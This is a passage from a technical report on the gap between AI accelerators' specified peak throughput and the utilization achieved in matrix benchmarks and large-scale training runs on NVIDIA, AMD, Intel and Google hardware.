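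At the power limit, data movement can also slow a chip even when it runs alongside computation. The roofline model counts no extra time for such transfers, but they use energy, so the chip has to run at a lower clock speed. Liu and colleagues examined an 8-bit multiplication on a B200 running at its 1,000-watt limit and found that data movement completely hidden behind computation took 17.9% of the energy. They wrote a program that works on wider tiles and so reads its inputs less often. Compared with the fastest program in NVIDIA's cuBLAS library, it needed 0.6% more clock cycles but 5.6% less energy, and it finished 5.2% sooner because the chip could sustain a higher clock speed. Over 60 matrix shapes from language models, the average gain was 4.9% on the B200 and 6.6% on the H100 NVL, a version of the H100 with a power limit of about 400 watts.

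Power limits also reduce throughput on other kinds of AI chip. *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance* (2026) reports tests on Tenstorrent's Wormhole, which has 64 cores and a peak of 64 TFLOP/s per chip. In its most precise mode, the chip hit its 85-watt limit with half its cores in use. With all 64 running, the clock fell to 57% of its nominal frequency and throughput leveled off at about 31 TFLOP/s. A less precise mode, which uses less energy per operation, reached about 60 TFLOP/s.

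### Padding

Matrix libraries divide the result of a multiplication into tiles and distribute these among the chip's processors. If the tiles don't fit exactly, the library pads the last ones with zeros, and the Tensor Cores compute them in full. One of NVIDIA's programs for the H100 uses tiles of 256 × 160. A 4,096 × 4,096 result is exactly 16 tiles high but 25.6 tiles wide, so the chip computes 26 columns of tiles and does 1.6% more work than necessary. For a 384 × 384 result, the same tiles would cover 512 × 480, which is 67% more work. Recent programs also group tiles into clusters. With clusters of two, a matrix exactly three tiles high gets a fourth row of tiles that contains only padding.

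Pedersen and colleagues counted the extra operations that padding adds to multiplications of square matrices with up to 16,384 rows. For matrices with at least 4,096 rows and dimensions divisible by 128, padding added 2% to 3% on average and about 9% at most. With arbitrary dimensions, it added around 5% on average and about 12% at most. Below 512 rows, it could add more than 50%, but large language models rarely use matrices that small.

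Overhead also depends on which program runs the multiplication. On the GB200, cuBLAS used the same family of programs for FP16, FP8 and NVFP4, and the three formats had almost identical overheads. For TF32 it used older families, which had higher overhead, especially on small matrices.

Padding lowers MFU, but the activity counter includes the extra operations. Developers can avoid most padding by choosing layer widths that fit the tiles. Tensor parallelism makes this harder because it cuts matrices into narrower pieces.

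### Low-precision formats

Pedersen and colleagues tested whether halving the number of bits doubles throughput on a GB200. They used square matrices of at least 4,096 rows, with TF32 as the baseline.

| Format on GB200 | Speed-up over TF32 in the specification | Measured speed-up | Speed-up estimated from hardware counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2 | 1.78 | 1.85 |
| FP8 | 4 | 3.27 | 3.51 |
| NVFP4 | 8 | 6.10 | 6.75 |

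BF16 reached 89% of the specified speed-up, FP8 82% and NVFP4 76%. Switching from BF16 to NVFP4 therefore made the multiplication 3.4 times as fast instead of four times. The ratios get closer to the specification as the matrices get larger.

Part of the loss comes from scaling factors. 8-bit and 4-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so groups of them share a scaling factor, which the chip has to load and apply. A typical FP8 tile needs 3 blocks of scaling factors, and a typical NVFP4 tile needs 12. The NVFP4 tile contains twice the arithmetic, but the chip's peak speed is also twice as high in NVFP4. Both tiles therefore take the same time at peak, and the chip has to handle four times as much scaling data per second with NVFP4.

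But scaling factors can't explain why BF16, which has none, also falls short. If the Tensor Cores were active for the same share of cycles and at the same clock in every format, the counter values in the table's last column would be exactly 2, 4 and 8. The 6.75 for NVFP4 means that the product of activity and clock was 16% lower than for TF32. The experiment does not separate the two, but power is a plausible cause, since energy per operation does not necessarily halve when the peak doubles. AMD's MI355X has the same peak for 6-bit and 4-bit numbers because both use the same circuits, but the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted that the 6-bit format would be at least 20% slower in practice because of the power limit.

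### The best rates measured so far

Stas Bekman's *Accelerator Benchmarks* includes a tool that searches for the highest matrix throughput a chip can achieve. It tries many shapes, times 100 repetitions of each after 50 warm-up runs, and reports the shape with the best average. The table shows Bekman's results for BF16, along with each chip's power limit divided by its peak.

| Chip | Dense BF16 peak, TFLOP/s | Best measured, TFLOP/s | Share of peak | Watts per TFLOP/s of peak |
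|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Gaudi 2 | 432 | 419 | 97% | 1.39 |
| NVIDIA A100 | 312 | 271 | 87% | 1.28 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 989 | 795 | 80% | 0.71 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 2,250 | 1,745 | 78% | 0.44 |
| NVIDIA GB200 | 2,500 | 1,822 | 73% | 0.48 |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | 1,677 | 1,243 | 74% | 0.54 |
| AMD MI300X | 1,307 | 668 | 51% | 0.57 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 785 | 60% | 0.77 |
| AMD MI355X | 2,516 | 1,565 | 62% | 0.56 |

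The MI355X's peak comes from SemiAnalysis' *AMD Instinct MI355X*. Bekman assumed 2,300 TFLOP/s, which gives 68%.

From the A100 to the B200, NVIDIA raised the peak more than sevenfold but the power limit only 2.5-fold. More efficient circuits made up for most of the difference, and the achievable share of peak fell by 9 percentage points. AMD's MI325X has the same peak as the MI300X but a power limit of 1,000 watts instead of 750, and it was 17% faster, although the two tests used different software versions. Power can't be the only reason for AMD's low shares, because the B200 and Gaudi 3 reach much higher shares with fewer watts per TFLOP/s.

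In matrix tests, the H100's advantage over the A100 is about 2.9-fold, close to the 3.2-fold in the specifications. Bekman's figures give this ratio, and so do those in *Democratizing AI* (2025), which describes training on three supercomputers. It measured 280 TFLOP/s on an A100 and cites an NVIDIA result of 813 for the GH200, which has the same peak as the H100. These results don't support Horace He's estimate that the real advantage was closer to 2-fold than to 3.2-fold, mainly because of power. If training sped up by less than 2.9-fold, the cause must lie mostly outside the multiplications.

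Results for the same chip differ by around 10%. The A100 reached 257 TFLOP/s in Horace He's test, 271 in Bekman's and 280 in *Democratizing AI*. The tests used different matrices and power limits. Bekman also saw differences of 5% or more among the eight GPUs in one server, partly because some get better cooling. In a training run, the faster GPUs have to wait for the slowest one.

A bigger concern is how long the tests last. Bekman's best result on the H100 requires an average clock of at least 1,470 MHz, well above the 1,352 MHz that Pedersen and colleagues observed under continuous load. At the speed of Bekman's result, 100 repetitions of the multiplication amount to only 14 milliseconds of work. The difference is larger for the GB200. A GB200 that multiplied FP16 matrices for 50 minutes had a hardware-counter utilization of about 55%, against 73% for Bekman's best shape. The machines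 may have had different power settings, so duration may not explain the whole difference, but the longer tests are more like training runs, which last for weeks.

### The MI300X against the H100

AMD's MI300X, launched in late 2023, shows how much specifications can mislead a buyer. Its dense BF16 peak is 32% higher than the H100's, and it has more memory and memory bandwidth. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024) spent five months testing the chips for SemiAnalysis's *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*. They used four matrix shapes from Meta's training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and one square matrix, all filled with normally distributed random numbers. They cleared the cache between repetitions and took the median. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so it had the same results as the H100.

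| Format | H100 and H200: measured, peak | MI300X: measured, peak | MI300X relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 720 of 989 TFLOP/s (73%) | 620 of 1,307 TFLOP/s (47%) | 14% slower |
| FP8 | 1,280 of 1,979 TFLOP/s (65%) | 990 of 2,614 TFLOP/s (38%) | 22% slower |

Even these figures overstate the performance customers got from the MI300X. The NVIDIA chips ran publicly available software, while the AMD chip needed a custom build by one of AMD's principal engineers, which took about five hours to compile. For months, two standard commands for the same multiplication had run at different speeds on the MI300X because one of them called the slower of AMD's two matrix libraries. AMD's software also picked an unsuitable algorithm for most matrix shapes, and users had to spend an hour or two tuning whenever they changed their model.

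Another benchmark circulating at the time showed the MI300X performing close to the H100. Patel and colleagues objected that it reported the fastest repetition instead of the median and did not clear the cache between repetitions.

The ranking in training depended on the software and the model. With AMD's public releases, the MI300X was slower than the H100 on every model tested. On Mistral 7B, which restricts attention to a window of recent tokens, the NVIDIA chips were more than 2.5 times as fast, a far larger gap than in the matrix tests. With an unreleased development build from December 2024, the MI300X was faster than both NVIDIA chips in BF16 on two Llama models. According to *AMD 2.0* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025), AMD put more work into its software after the article appeared.

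### Which peak to divide by

If no program can reach the peak on the specification sheet, it may seem more sensible to divide by the best measured rate. *Accelerator Benchmarks* argues for this because engineers who compare their software with an unreachable number can't tell when to stop optimizing. Meta's 41% on H100s corresponds to about 405 TFLOP/s, which is 51% of Bekman's best rate and 56% of the SemiAnalysis figure. Meta's run fell 59 percentage points short of the peak, and a single multiplication would also have fallen 20 to 27 points short. Meta's engineers could look for improvements in the remaining 32 to 39 points. This split is approximate, because a chip that spends part of its time waiting for the network uses less power and may run its multiplications at a higher clock.

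The achievable rate is the better yardstick for diagnosing software, provided engineers measure it on their own chips with their own model's matrix shapes. But it is seriously flawed as a standard for published figures because it changes with the software. Bekman measured 450 TFLOP/s on an MI300X with version 6.1 of AMD's software and 668 with version 6.3. A training run that sustained 400 TFLOP/s would have scored 89% by the first figure and 60% by the second, without any change in its speed. A poor matrix library would therefore make a manufacturer's chips look efficient. The specification peak is also arbitrary, but it stays fixed, and anyone can check it against the chip's design.

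To convert a utilization percentage back to throughput, readers also have to multiply it by the same peak the author used to calculate it. Taking 56% of 989 TFLOP/s would put Meta's throughput at 554 TFLOP/s, which is 37% too high.

Buyers need throughput per dollar, which doesn't require a ratio to any peak. SemiAnalysis' *MI300X vs H100* estimates the hourly cost at specialized cloud companies as $1.16 for an MI300X and $1.55 for an H100. At those prices, the MI300X offers 77% more TFLOP/s per dollar of hourly cost based on BF16 peaks, but 15% more based on the matrix rates measured in December 2024. The measured rates are the better guide, though they still leave out attention, communication and everything else in training. Patel and colleagues found that the MI300X, running AMD's public software, delivered less training per dollar than the H100.

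The choice of matrices also affects such comparisons, because a search for the best shape favors a chip that is fast on one unusual multiplication. AMD now publishes two measured figures, described in *Posts by Evan Masters*, a page on its technical blog. Max-achievable FLOPs is the highest sustained rate across a range of matrix sizes. Typical attained FLOPs, introduced in October 2026, is closer to what a buyer would get. It is the average rate over a representative set of multiplications that the testers fix in advance, weighted by the operations in each.

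Even a good average over matrix multiplications can hide large differences between chips. In Bekman's tests, NVIDIA's B300 reached 1,769 TFLOP/s in BF16, 1% more than the B200. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, compared servers with eight of each chip. The B300 was 24% to 27% slower at generating text with a 70-billion-parameter model and took up to eight times as long to train a vision model for 3D data. On the image-recognition models where it trailed, it drew only 36% to 53% of its 1,100-watt limit, so the power limit did not slow it. Zand and colleagues attribute its slower speed on those models to the time individual kernels took. They also found that two servers with identical B300 chips differed by a factor of 2.1 in the time to the first token of a response, solely because one ran a development version of the software.

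## Experiments that vary the number of GPUs

A single large matrix multiplication reaches 73% to 80% of an H100's BF16 peak, but a training run on thousands of H100s reaches roughly half of peak. Researchers run the same job on different numbers of chips to measure how much of this difference comes from cluster size.

Experiments vary the number of GPUs in two ways. In weak scaling, the work per chip stays fixed. Each chip usually gets the same amount of text per batch, so doubling the number of chips doubles the batch size. In strong scaling, the batch size stays fixed and more chips share the work. Scaling efficiency is the throughput per chip on the larger cluster divided by the throughput per chip on the smaller one. If both clusters use the same model, chip and number format, it equals the ratio of their MFUs, so a drop in MFU from 50% to 45% means a scaling efficiency of 90%.

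Strong scaling is harder because each chip has less computation to run alongside its data transfers. *MegaScale* (2024), which describes ByteDance's training system, calls strong scaling the more realistic test because engineers can't enlarge the batch indefinitely as they add chips.

Some weak-scaling tests enlarge the model instead of the batch. Google ran such a test on 64 to 2,048 of its TPU v4 chips, with models of 32 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and MFU stayed between 45% and 56%. When the model grew only in proportion to the square root of the number of chips, from 18 billion to 101 billion parameters, MFU was 44% to 50%.

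### A small model on up to 2,048 H100s

In *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024), Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University measured how a 7-billion-parameter model trains on 8 to 2,048 H100s. They used BF16 and eight-GPU servers, each with 400 GB/s of InfiniBand bandwidth, and averaged every measurement over 50 training steps.

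The tests used fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), which saves memory because each GPU permanently stores only a small share of the model. Before the GPUs compute a layer, they collect the missing parameters from each other in an operation called an all-gather. After the backward pass, a reduce-scatter adds up the gradients and leaves each GPU with the sums for its own share.

In the weak-scaling test, each GPU received two examples of 4,096 tokens per step. Up to 128 GPUs, most transfers ran alongside computation. From 128 to 2,048 GPUs, throughput per GPU fell by 37%, so 16 times as many GPUs trained the model only 10 times as fast. Power per GPU fell by 6%, from 658 to 620 watts, so the 2,048-GPU cluster processed about a third fewer tokens per joule than the 128-GPU cluster.

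Network bandwidth doesn't explain this drop. In each step, a server has to receive about 14 GB of parameters and, in a 16-bit format, another 14 GB of gradients. At 400 GB/s this takes 0.07 seconds. The computation takes 0.35 seconds even at the H100's BF16 peak, which leaves plenty of time for the transfers to run in parallel.

The cause is latency. NVIDIA's communication library performs all-gathers and reduce-scatters by passing data around a ring of GPUs, so the number of steps grows with the number of GPUs. If each step took 5 microseconds, one trip around 2,048 GPUs would take 10 milliseconds. Each of the model's 32 layers has one all-gather and one reduce-scatter, so the delays would total 0.66 seconds per batch, compared with 0.04 seconds on 128 GPUs. Latency slows ordinary data parallelism less because its all-reduce can use a tree, which needs far fewer steps than a ring.

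Adding tensor parallelism recovered most of the lost speed. If four GPUs in a server split each layer, the rings have 512 members instead of 2,048. On 2,048 GPUs, Fernandez and colleagues found that tensor parallelism raised throughput by 53% and power by only 30 watts per GPU. That brings throughput per GPU back to about 96% of what FSDP alone achieved on 128 GPUs. The 37% loss therefore comes mainly from using FSDP alone on a cluster too large for it.

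The team's strong-scaling test fixed the batch at 32 examples and used the fastest combination of methods at each cluster size. MFU fell from 40% on 2 servers to less than 15% on 32 servers (256 GPUs), so 16 times the hardware gave less than 6 times the speed. But the batch contained only 131,000 tokens, while large training runs use millions. On 32 servers, each GPU had 512 tokens per batch, or 22 milliseconds of work at peak throughput. The team also trained models of 7 billion and 70 billion parameters on 512 to 2,048 GPUs with a fixed batch, and reported utilization losses of more than 30%.

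### Runs on NVIDIA's own cluster

*H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025), another SemiAnalysis article, reports much more favorable results from weak-scaling runs of two Llama 3 models on Eos, NVIDIA's internal H100 cluster. The runs used scripts from NVIDIA's benchmarking team and Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's own training software. NVIDIA treats the results as reference values that cloud providers should match.

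| Model and format | Peak per H100 | Number of H100s | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, BF16 | 989 TFLOP/s | 576 to 2,304 | about 54% at all sizes |
| Llama 3 405B, FP8 | 1,979 TFLOP/s | 576 to 2,304 | about 43% at all sizes |
| Llama 3 70B, BF16 | 989 TFLOP/s | 64 to 2,048 | 54.5% falling to 53.7% |
| Llama 3 70B, FP8 | 1,979 TFLOP/s | 64 to 2,048 | 38.1% falling to 35.5% |

For the 70-billion-parameter model, utilization fell by 0.8 percentage points in BF16, a relative drop of 1.5%. In FP8 it fell by 2.6 points, a relative drop of 7%, although the article reports 10%. The FP8 run was about 1.4 times as fast, so the same delay per step would have lowered its utilization by only about 2%. Probably some transfers that were just short enough to overlap fully with the BF16 computation took longer than the faster FP8 computation.

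### Why the results differ

Both teams used H100 servers with the same InfiniBand bandwidth, so the network hardware is an unlikely explanation. The teams differed mainly in how they divided the work. In the NVIDIA runs, 16 GPUs shared each copy of the 70-billion-parameter model through tensor, pipeline and context parallelism. On 2,048 GPUs there were 128 copies to synchronize, whereas with FSDP alone all 2,048 GPUs had to take part in every exchange.

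Other developers have fixed the same problem by changing only how the work was divided. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model from the Korean company Upstage, throughput with FSDP dropped from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second as the number of servers rose from 16 to 60. The developers then switched to hybrid sharding, in which each group of 10 servers holds a complete copy of the model and gathers parameters only within the group. This raised throughput on 60 servers to 5,400 tokens per second, 2% below the level on 16.

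The team behind the PyTorch training library also used hybrid sharding to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on B200s. Performance differed by about 5% between 4 and 188 servers. *TorchTitan* (2024), a paper on a training system built on PyTorch, gives the rule of thumb that FSDP alone is often enough for up to about 512 GPUs.

The amount of work per GPU matters just as much, especially in strong scaling. NVIDIA's *Megatron LM* page describes training a version of GPT-3 with slightly more than 175 billion parameters on 96 to 4,608 H100s, using a fixed batch of 1,152 sequences. MFU fell from 47% to 42%, which NVIDIA attributes to exposed communication. This relative loss of 11% on 48 times as many GPUs is far smaller than the loss in the 32-example test, in which the cluster grew only 16-fold. NVIDIA also published results for nine models with 2.1 billion to 509 billion parameters, each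 run on two cluster sizes with the same batch size. Using three or four times as many H100s lowered MFU by 1 to 5 percentage points.

A larger model takes more arithmetic per token, which gives each GPU more time to hide a fixed delay, but it also has more parameters and gradients for GPUs to exchange. When Fernandez and colleagues compared models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the larger ones had more exposed communication and lower utilization. Longer sequences had the opposite effect, since they add computation without adding to the exchange of parameters. Model size alone therefore can't explain why the Llama 3 runs scaled so well.

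Software tuning also matters, even in small clusters. The Kempner Institute's *Benchmarks* page lists BF16 tests on servers with four H200s each. With a 13-billion-parameter model, the best MFU fell from 44.4% on 8 GPUs to 33.7% on 16. The NVIDIA runs reached 54.5% on 64 GPUs with a larger model. A low MFU on a few dozen GPUs thus reflects the setup more than the limits of the hardware.

### Tests on more than 10,000 chips

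Besides *MegaScale*, two sources give results for the same model on clusters of different sizes, above and below 10,000 chips. *AXLearn* (2025) describes Apple's training software, which the company tested on Google's TPUs. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) tests a new NVIDIA method on GB300s, which, like GB200s, come in racks of 72 GPUs.

| Test | Scaling | Smaller cluster | Larger cluster | Change per chip |
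|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MegaScale*, 175B model, A100-generation GPUs | Strong | 59.1% MFU on 3,072 | 55.2% MFU on 12,288 | −7% |
| The same test with Megatron-LM | Strong | 48.7% MFU on 3,072 | 41.2% MFU on 12,288 | −15% |
| *AXLearn*, 150B model, TPUs | Weak | 40.6% MFU on 8,192 | 37.6% MFU on 32,768 | −7% |
| Fan and colleagues, 2T mixture-of-experts model, GB300 | Weak | 1,079 TFLOP/s on 4,096 | 1,060 TFLOP/s on 12,288 | −2% |
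| The same model | Strong | 1,156 TFLOP/s on 6,144 | 1,060 TFLOP/s on 12,288 | −8% |

The MFU figures for ByteDance's GPUs imply a peak of about 312 TFLOP/s, the 16-bit peak of an A100. The batch had 6,144 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so even with 12,288 GPUs, each GPU had 1,024 tokens to process. Because the model was large, this required about 3.4 seconds of arithmetic at peak throughput, more than 150 times the arithmetic per GPU in the smallest case tested by Fernandez and colleagues.

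ByteDance's results closely fit a formula in which each batch takes a fixed overhead of roughly 0.6 seconds plus the time for computation divided evenly among the GPUs. A batch took 23.66 seconds on 3,072 GPUs and 6.34 seconds on 12,288, and the formula predicts 12.1 seconds on 6,144, close to the measured 12.21. Pipeline parallelism accounts for part of the fixed overhead. ByteDance used 8 pipeline stages with 6 groups of layers per GPU. If each microbatch is one sequence, the pipeline is idle for 0.9% of the time on 3,072 GPUs and 3.5% on 12,288, which would explain about two fifths of the lost utilization. Most of the rest is probably communication that the software can't overlap with computation.

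The comparison with Megatron-LM is less controlled because ByteDance also changed the model. In a separate test on 256 GPUs, ByteDance's changes raised MFU by 17.6 percentage points, from 47.7% to 65.3%. Changes to the model's layers and attention contributed 5.6 points, better overlap of communication and computation added 6.2, and tripling the batch size added 3.0. Faster kernels and smaller fixes contributed the remaining 2.8.

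The difference between Megatron-LM and ByteDance's system was smaller in weak scaling. With a 530-billion-parameter model and one sequence per GPU, Megatron-LM's utilization fell by 1.6 percentage points as the number of GPUs rose to 11,200, while ByteDance's system scaled almost linearly.

Apple's results show that a model can have high scaling efficiency but low MFU. When the number of chips training a 150-billion-parameter model quadrupled from 8,192 to 32,768, MFU fell only 3.0 percentage points, but it started at 40.6%. Apple had to limit the total batch on 32,768 chips so that the model would still learn well, and it kept the same small batch per chip in the 8,192-chip test. A 70-billion-parameter model with 16 times as much text per chip had an MFU of 63.0% on 256 chips and 52.4% on 4,096. Its scaling efficiency was lower, at 83%, but each chip used a much larger share of its peak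 throughput. The models also differ in size and sequence length, so the batch limit may not account for the whole difference in MFU.

Of these tests, Google's used the most chips. *Google Cloud demonstrates the world's largest distributed training job* (Anantharaman, 2023) describes jobs on 1 to 160 pods of 256 TPU v5e chips, and then on 199 pods, or 50,944 chips. The best single-pod MFU in BF16 was 66.86%, against a peak of 197 TFLOP/s per chip. In 8-bit integer format, the full cluster sustained 5.32 quintillion operations per second, which is 53% of its 16-bit peak but only about 27% of its 8-bit peak.

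Some of Google's bottlenecks appeared only in large training jobs. Transfers between the TPUs and their host computers grew in proportion to the number of pods until engineers changed the software. With 64 or more pods, reading training data from storage also slowed the jobs, and Google solved this by having only some of the machines load data.

### Waiting for the slowest GPU

Larger clusters also lose time because their GPUs don't all finish at the same moment. ByteDance found that certain servers took about 10% longer than others to do the same computation, and removing them raised MFU by about 0.7 percentage points. Other delays moved from one GPU to another. For example, irregular memory cleanup by the software made GPUs start their gradient exchange at different times, and all of them had to wait for the last one.

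Fan and colleagues measured this effect on 256 to 1,024 GB300s. With NVIDIA's existing FSDP software, throughput per GPU fell by 21% on one mixture-of-experts model and by 13% on another. The software split the parameters among groups of 64 GPUs at every cluster size, so longer rings didn't cause the drop. On the first model, computation time changed by less than 2%, but the time the backward pass stalled waiting for parameters rose from 0.34 to 1.26 seconds per step. On 512 GPUs, this stall varied between 0.39 and 0.93 seconds from step to step, almost entirely because the groups waited different lengths of time for their last GPU to start.

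The new method lost less than 2% on the same two models. In the older software, the backward pass through a block of layers can't begin until all the block's parameters have arrived. The new software makes each matrix multiplication wait only for its own parameters and requests them earlier, which gives a late GPU more time to catch up.

The 98% weak-scaling efficiency on 12,288 GPUs may still slightly overstate how well training scales. Those runs used Muon, an algorithm for updating parameters that itself requires many matrix multiplications. The copies of the model split this work, so each GPU does less of it in a larger cluster. The throughput of 1,060 TFLOP/s per GPU is also only 21% utilization, if the GB300 has the same FP8 peak as the GB200, 5,000 TFLOP/s.

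### Benchmarks that measure training time

MLPerf, an industry benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. It covers larger Blackwell clusters than most research papers. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), CoreWeave reports that DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, took 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GB300s, 3.09 minutes on 4,096 and 2.02 minutes on 8,192.

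The first doubling of the cluster made training 1.79 times as fast and the second 1.53 times, so quadrupling the cluster gave 2.7 times the speed, an efficiency of 69%. CoreWeave calls this near-linear. Cisco reports an efficiency of 76% to 80% per doubling for smaller language models. NVIDIA reports an efficiency of 85% for Llama 3.1 405B when going from 512 to 5,120 Blackwell GPUs.

These percentages aren't changes in MFU. Larger clusters often use larger batches, and a model may then need more tokens to reach the same quality. Training time can also change when hardware speed doesn't. HPE cut the training time for Llama 3.1 405B on a single GB300 rack from 475 to 50 minutes by shortening the warm-up phase and using a smaller batch.

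Software changes between rounds also complicate comparisons. NVIDIA needed 10.9 minutes to train GPT-3 on 3,584 H100s in 2023 and 3.4 minutes on 11,616 a year later. Both the cluster and the speed grew by a factor of 3.2, but software improvements may have offset efficiency losses from the larger cluster.

### Clusters larger than the public tests

Companies now describe much larger clusters than they have tested in public. According to NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*, production runs can span hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Google Cloud says that a single network can connect more than 100,000 of its Trillium chips and that one training job can scale to hundreds of thousands. The controlled tests above used at most 12,288 GPUs or 50,944 TPU chips.

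The H100 results with MFU figures stop at 4,608 GPUs, well short of the 16,000 on which Meta trained Llama 3. The broadest set of experiments is the basis of a guide described in The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how to train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*. It includes more than 4,000 scaling experiments, none of them on more than 512 GPUs.

Extrapolating from the existing tests gives only a rough estimate of MFU on larger clusters. If ByteDance's fixed overhead of 0.6 seconds per batch stayed the same, training the 175-billion-parameter model on 49,152 GPUs with the same batch size would lower MFU from 55% to about 43%. With twice the batch size, MFU would be about 50%. Neither estimate accounts for the additional slow or faulty machines in a cluster of that size.

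## Experiments that vary the GPU generation, number format or software

A chip with three times the peak throughput trains a model three times as fast only if MFU stays the same. For two chips that run the same job, the speed-up is the ratio of their peaks multiplied by the ratio of their MFUs. The same rule applies to two number formats on one chip.

### From the A100 to the H100

Fernandez and colleagues ran the same BF16 training job, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, on A100s and H100s. They tried many combinations of tensor and pipeline parallelism on each chip and compared the fastest, so neither chip ran with settings chosen for the other. MFU was 59.67% on the A100 and 40.77% on the H100, a relative drop of 32%. The A100's peak is 312 TFLOP/s and the H100's is 990, so they delivered about 186 and 404 TFLOP/s respectively. The H100 was therefore 2.2 times as fast, although its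 peak is 3.2 times as high.

The researchers attribute the drop to exposed communication, which rose by 12.83%. From the A100 to the H100, BF16 throughput more than tripled but NVLink bandwidth grew by only 50%, so some transfers that overlapped with computation on the A100 left the H100 idle.

A rough calculation supports this explanation. If a training step takes 100 milliseconds on A100s at 59.67% MFU, the arithmetic would take 59.7 milliseconds at peak speed, and everything else would account for the other 40.3. On H100s, the same step would take 46.1 milliseconds, with 18.8 for arithmetic at peak speed and 27.3 for everything else. The arithmetic time shrank 3.2-fold, but the remaining time shrank only 1.5-fold, about as much as NVLink bandwidth grew.

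"Everything else" also includes the time lost because the chips can't sustain their peak even in matrix multiplication. In tests of single matrix multiplications, the H100 was about 2.9 times as fast as the A100. The shortfall in multiplication speed therefore explains the drop from 3.2 to 2.9, and the rest of the training job explains the larger drop from 2.9 to 2.2.

The same team found that utilization rose from the V100 to the A100. It credits better attention kernels and hardware improvements in the A100. This comparison is less controlled, because the V100 tests used FP16 and half as much text per GPU.

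### A year of software updates on the same H100s

The 2.2-fold gain also depends on the software the team used in 2024. Patel and Nishball measured how much NVIDIA's training software improved during that year by training the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 128 H100s with successive versions. The batch was always 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Tensor parallelism split each layer across four GPUs. Splitting it across all eight GPUs in a server would have cut the 12,288-wide matrices into slices 1,536 wide, which have a lower arithmetic intensity.

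Between January and December 2024, MFU in BF16 rose from 34% to 54% of the H100's 989 TFLOP/s peak, and the article puts the increase in throughput at 57%. In FP8, MFU rose from 29.5% to 39.5% of 1,979 TFLOP/s, which made training 34% faster. Patel and Nishball credit NVIDIA's engineers, who wrote communication routines that occupy fewer of the GPU's processors and faster kernels that fuse several steps. By January 2024, customers had been deploying H100s in large numbers for about a year.

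A comparison at launch therefore favors the old chip, because engineers have had years to tune software for it. ByteDance's tests of a 175-billion-parameter model give a rough idea of the size of this effect. On 256 A100-generation GPUs, Megatron-LM reached 47.7% MFU, or about 149 TFLOP/s per GPU. The H100 runs in BF16 were 2.3 times as fast as that in January 2024 and 3.6 times as fast in December, and the December figure is higher than the ratio of the chips' peaks. But ByteDance's own software reached 65.3% MFU on the older chips, and the December H100 runs were only 2.6 times as fast as that. Different companies ran these tests on clusters of different sizes, so the ratios are approximate.

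The gains from software updates shrink as a chip gets older. Patel and Nishball found that training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on H100s became only slightly faster between November 2024 and April 2025. NVIDIA's *Performance Summary*, a page of benchmark results that the company updates with its software releases, listed 727 TFLOP/s per H100 for Llama 3 70B in FP8 in September 2025 and 736 in early 2026, an increase of 1%.

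Outdated settings can reduce utilization as much as immature software does. Lowman, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible MFU optimization techniques to boost your training efficiency*, tuned the TorchTitan training system for Blackwell chips. They work for Lambda, which rents out NVIDIA GPUs and benefits from high utilization figures.

| Model, BF16, 8,192-token sequences | GPUs | Peak per GPU | MFU with default settings | MFU after tuning |
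|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 B200s | 2,250 TFLOP/s | 44.5% | 55.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16 B200s | 2,250 TFLOP/s | 23.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 128 GB300s | 2,500 TFLOP/s | 28.6% | 52.7% |

The paper cites a BF16 peak of 5,000 TFLOP/s for the GB300, but 52.7% of that would exceed the chip's dense peak, so the table uses an assumed peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s.

The default settings for the 70-billion-parameter model were meant for A100s. They split every layer across eight GPUs and recomputed all activations to save memory. With these settings, each B200 delivered about 536 TFLOP/s, almost exactly what NVIDIA's tuned runs achieved on H100s with a Llama model of the same size. Because a B200 has more memory, the Lambda team could stop splitting the layers and recompute only selected activations, which doubled the speed. After tuning, the B200 was about 2.1 times as fast as the H100,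 while its peak throughput is 2.3 times as high.

In the 8-billion-parameter job, much of the gain came from fusing small operations into the matrix multiplications. Separate element-by-element additions fell from 14.8% of step time to 1.5%, and matrix multiplication's share rose from 56% to 69%.

Several details make Lambda's results look better. The team counts attention between all pairs of tokens, which adds about 7% to the FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter model. It also stored the main copy of the weights in 16 bits instead of 32, which frees memory but reduces numerical precision, so the tuned job is not quite identical to the original. The paper's main claim is a gain of more than 25% over an "industry baseline" of 40% MFU. The sources for that baseline include Meta's Llama 3 run on 16,000 GPUs, while Lambda used at most 128.

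### BF16, FP8 and NVFP4 in full training jobs

Utilization usually falls when a job switches to a format with fewer bits, even though training speeds up. In Patel and Nishball's Llama 3 405B runs on H100s, BF16 achieved 534 TFLOP/s per GPU, 54% of its 989 TFLOP/s peak, while FP8 achieved 851 TFLOP/s, 43% of its 1,979 TFLOP/s peak. FP8 was therefore about 1.6 times as fast, although its peak is twice as high.

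The table compares this result with other jobs. The Blackwell results come from *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes NVIDIA's training software, and from the June and August 2026 editions of NVIDIA's *Performance Summary*. MXFP8 is one of the 8-bit formats with shared scaling factors. NVIDIA states that peak 4-bit throughput per clock cycle is twice the 8-bit peak on the first Blackwell chips and three times the 8-bit peak on Blackwell Ultra, the version in the GB300.

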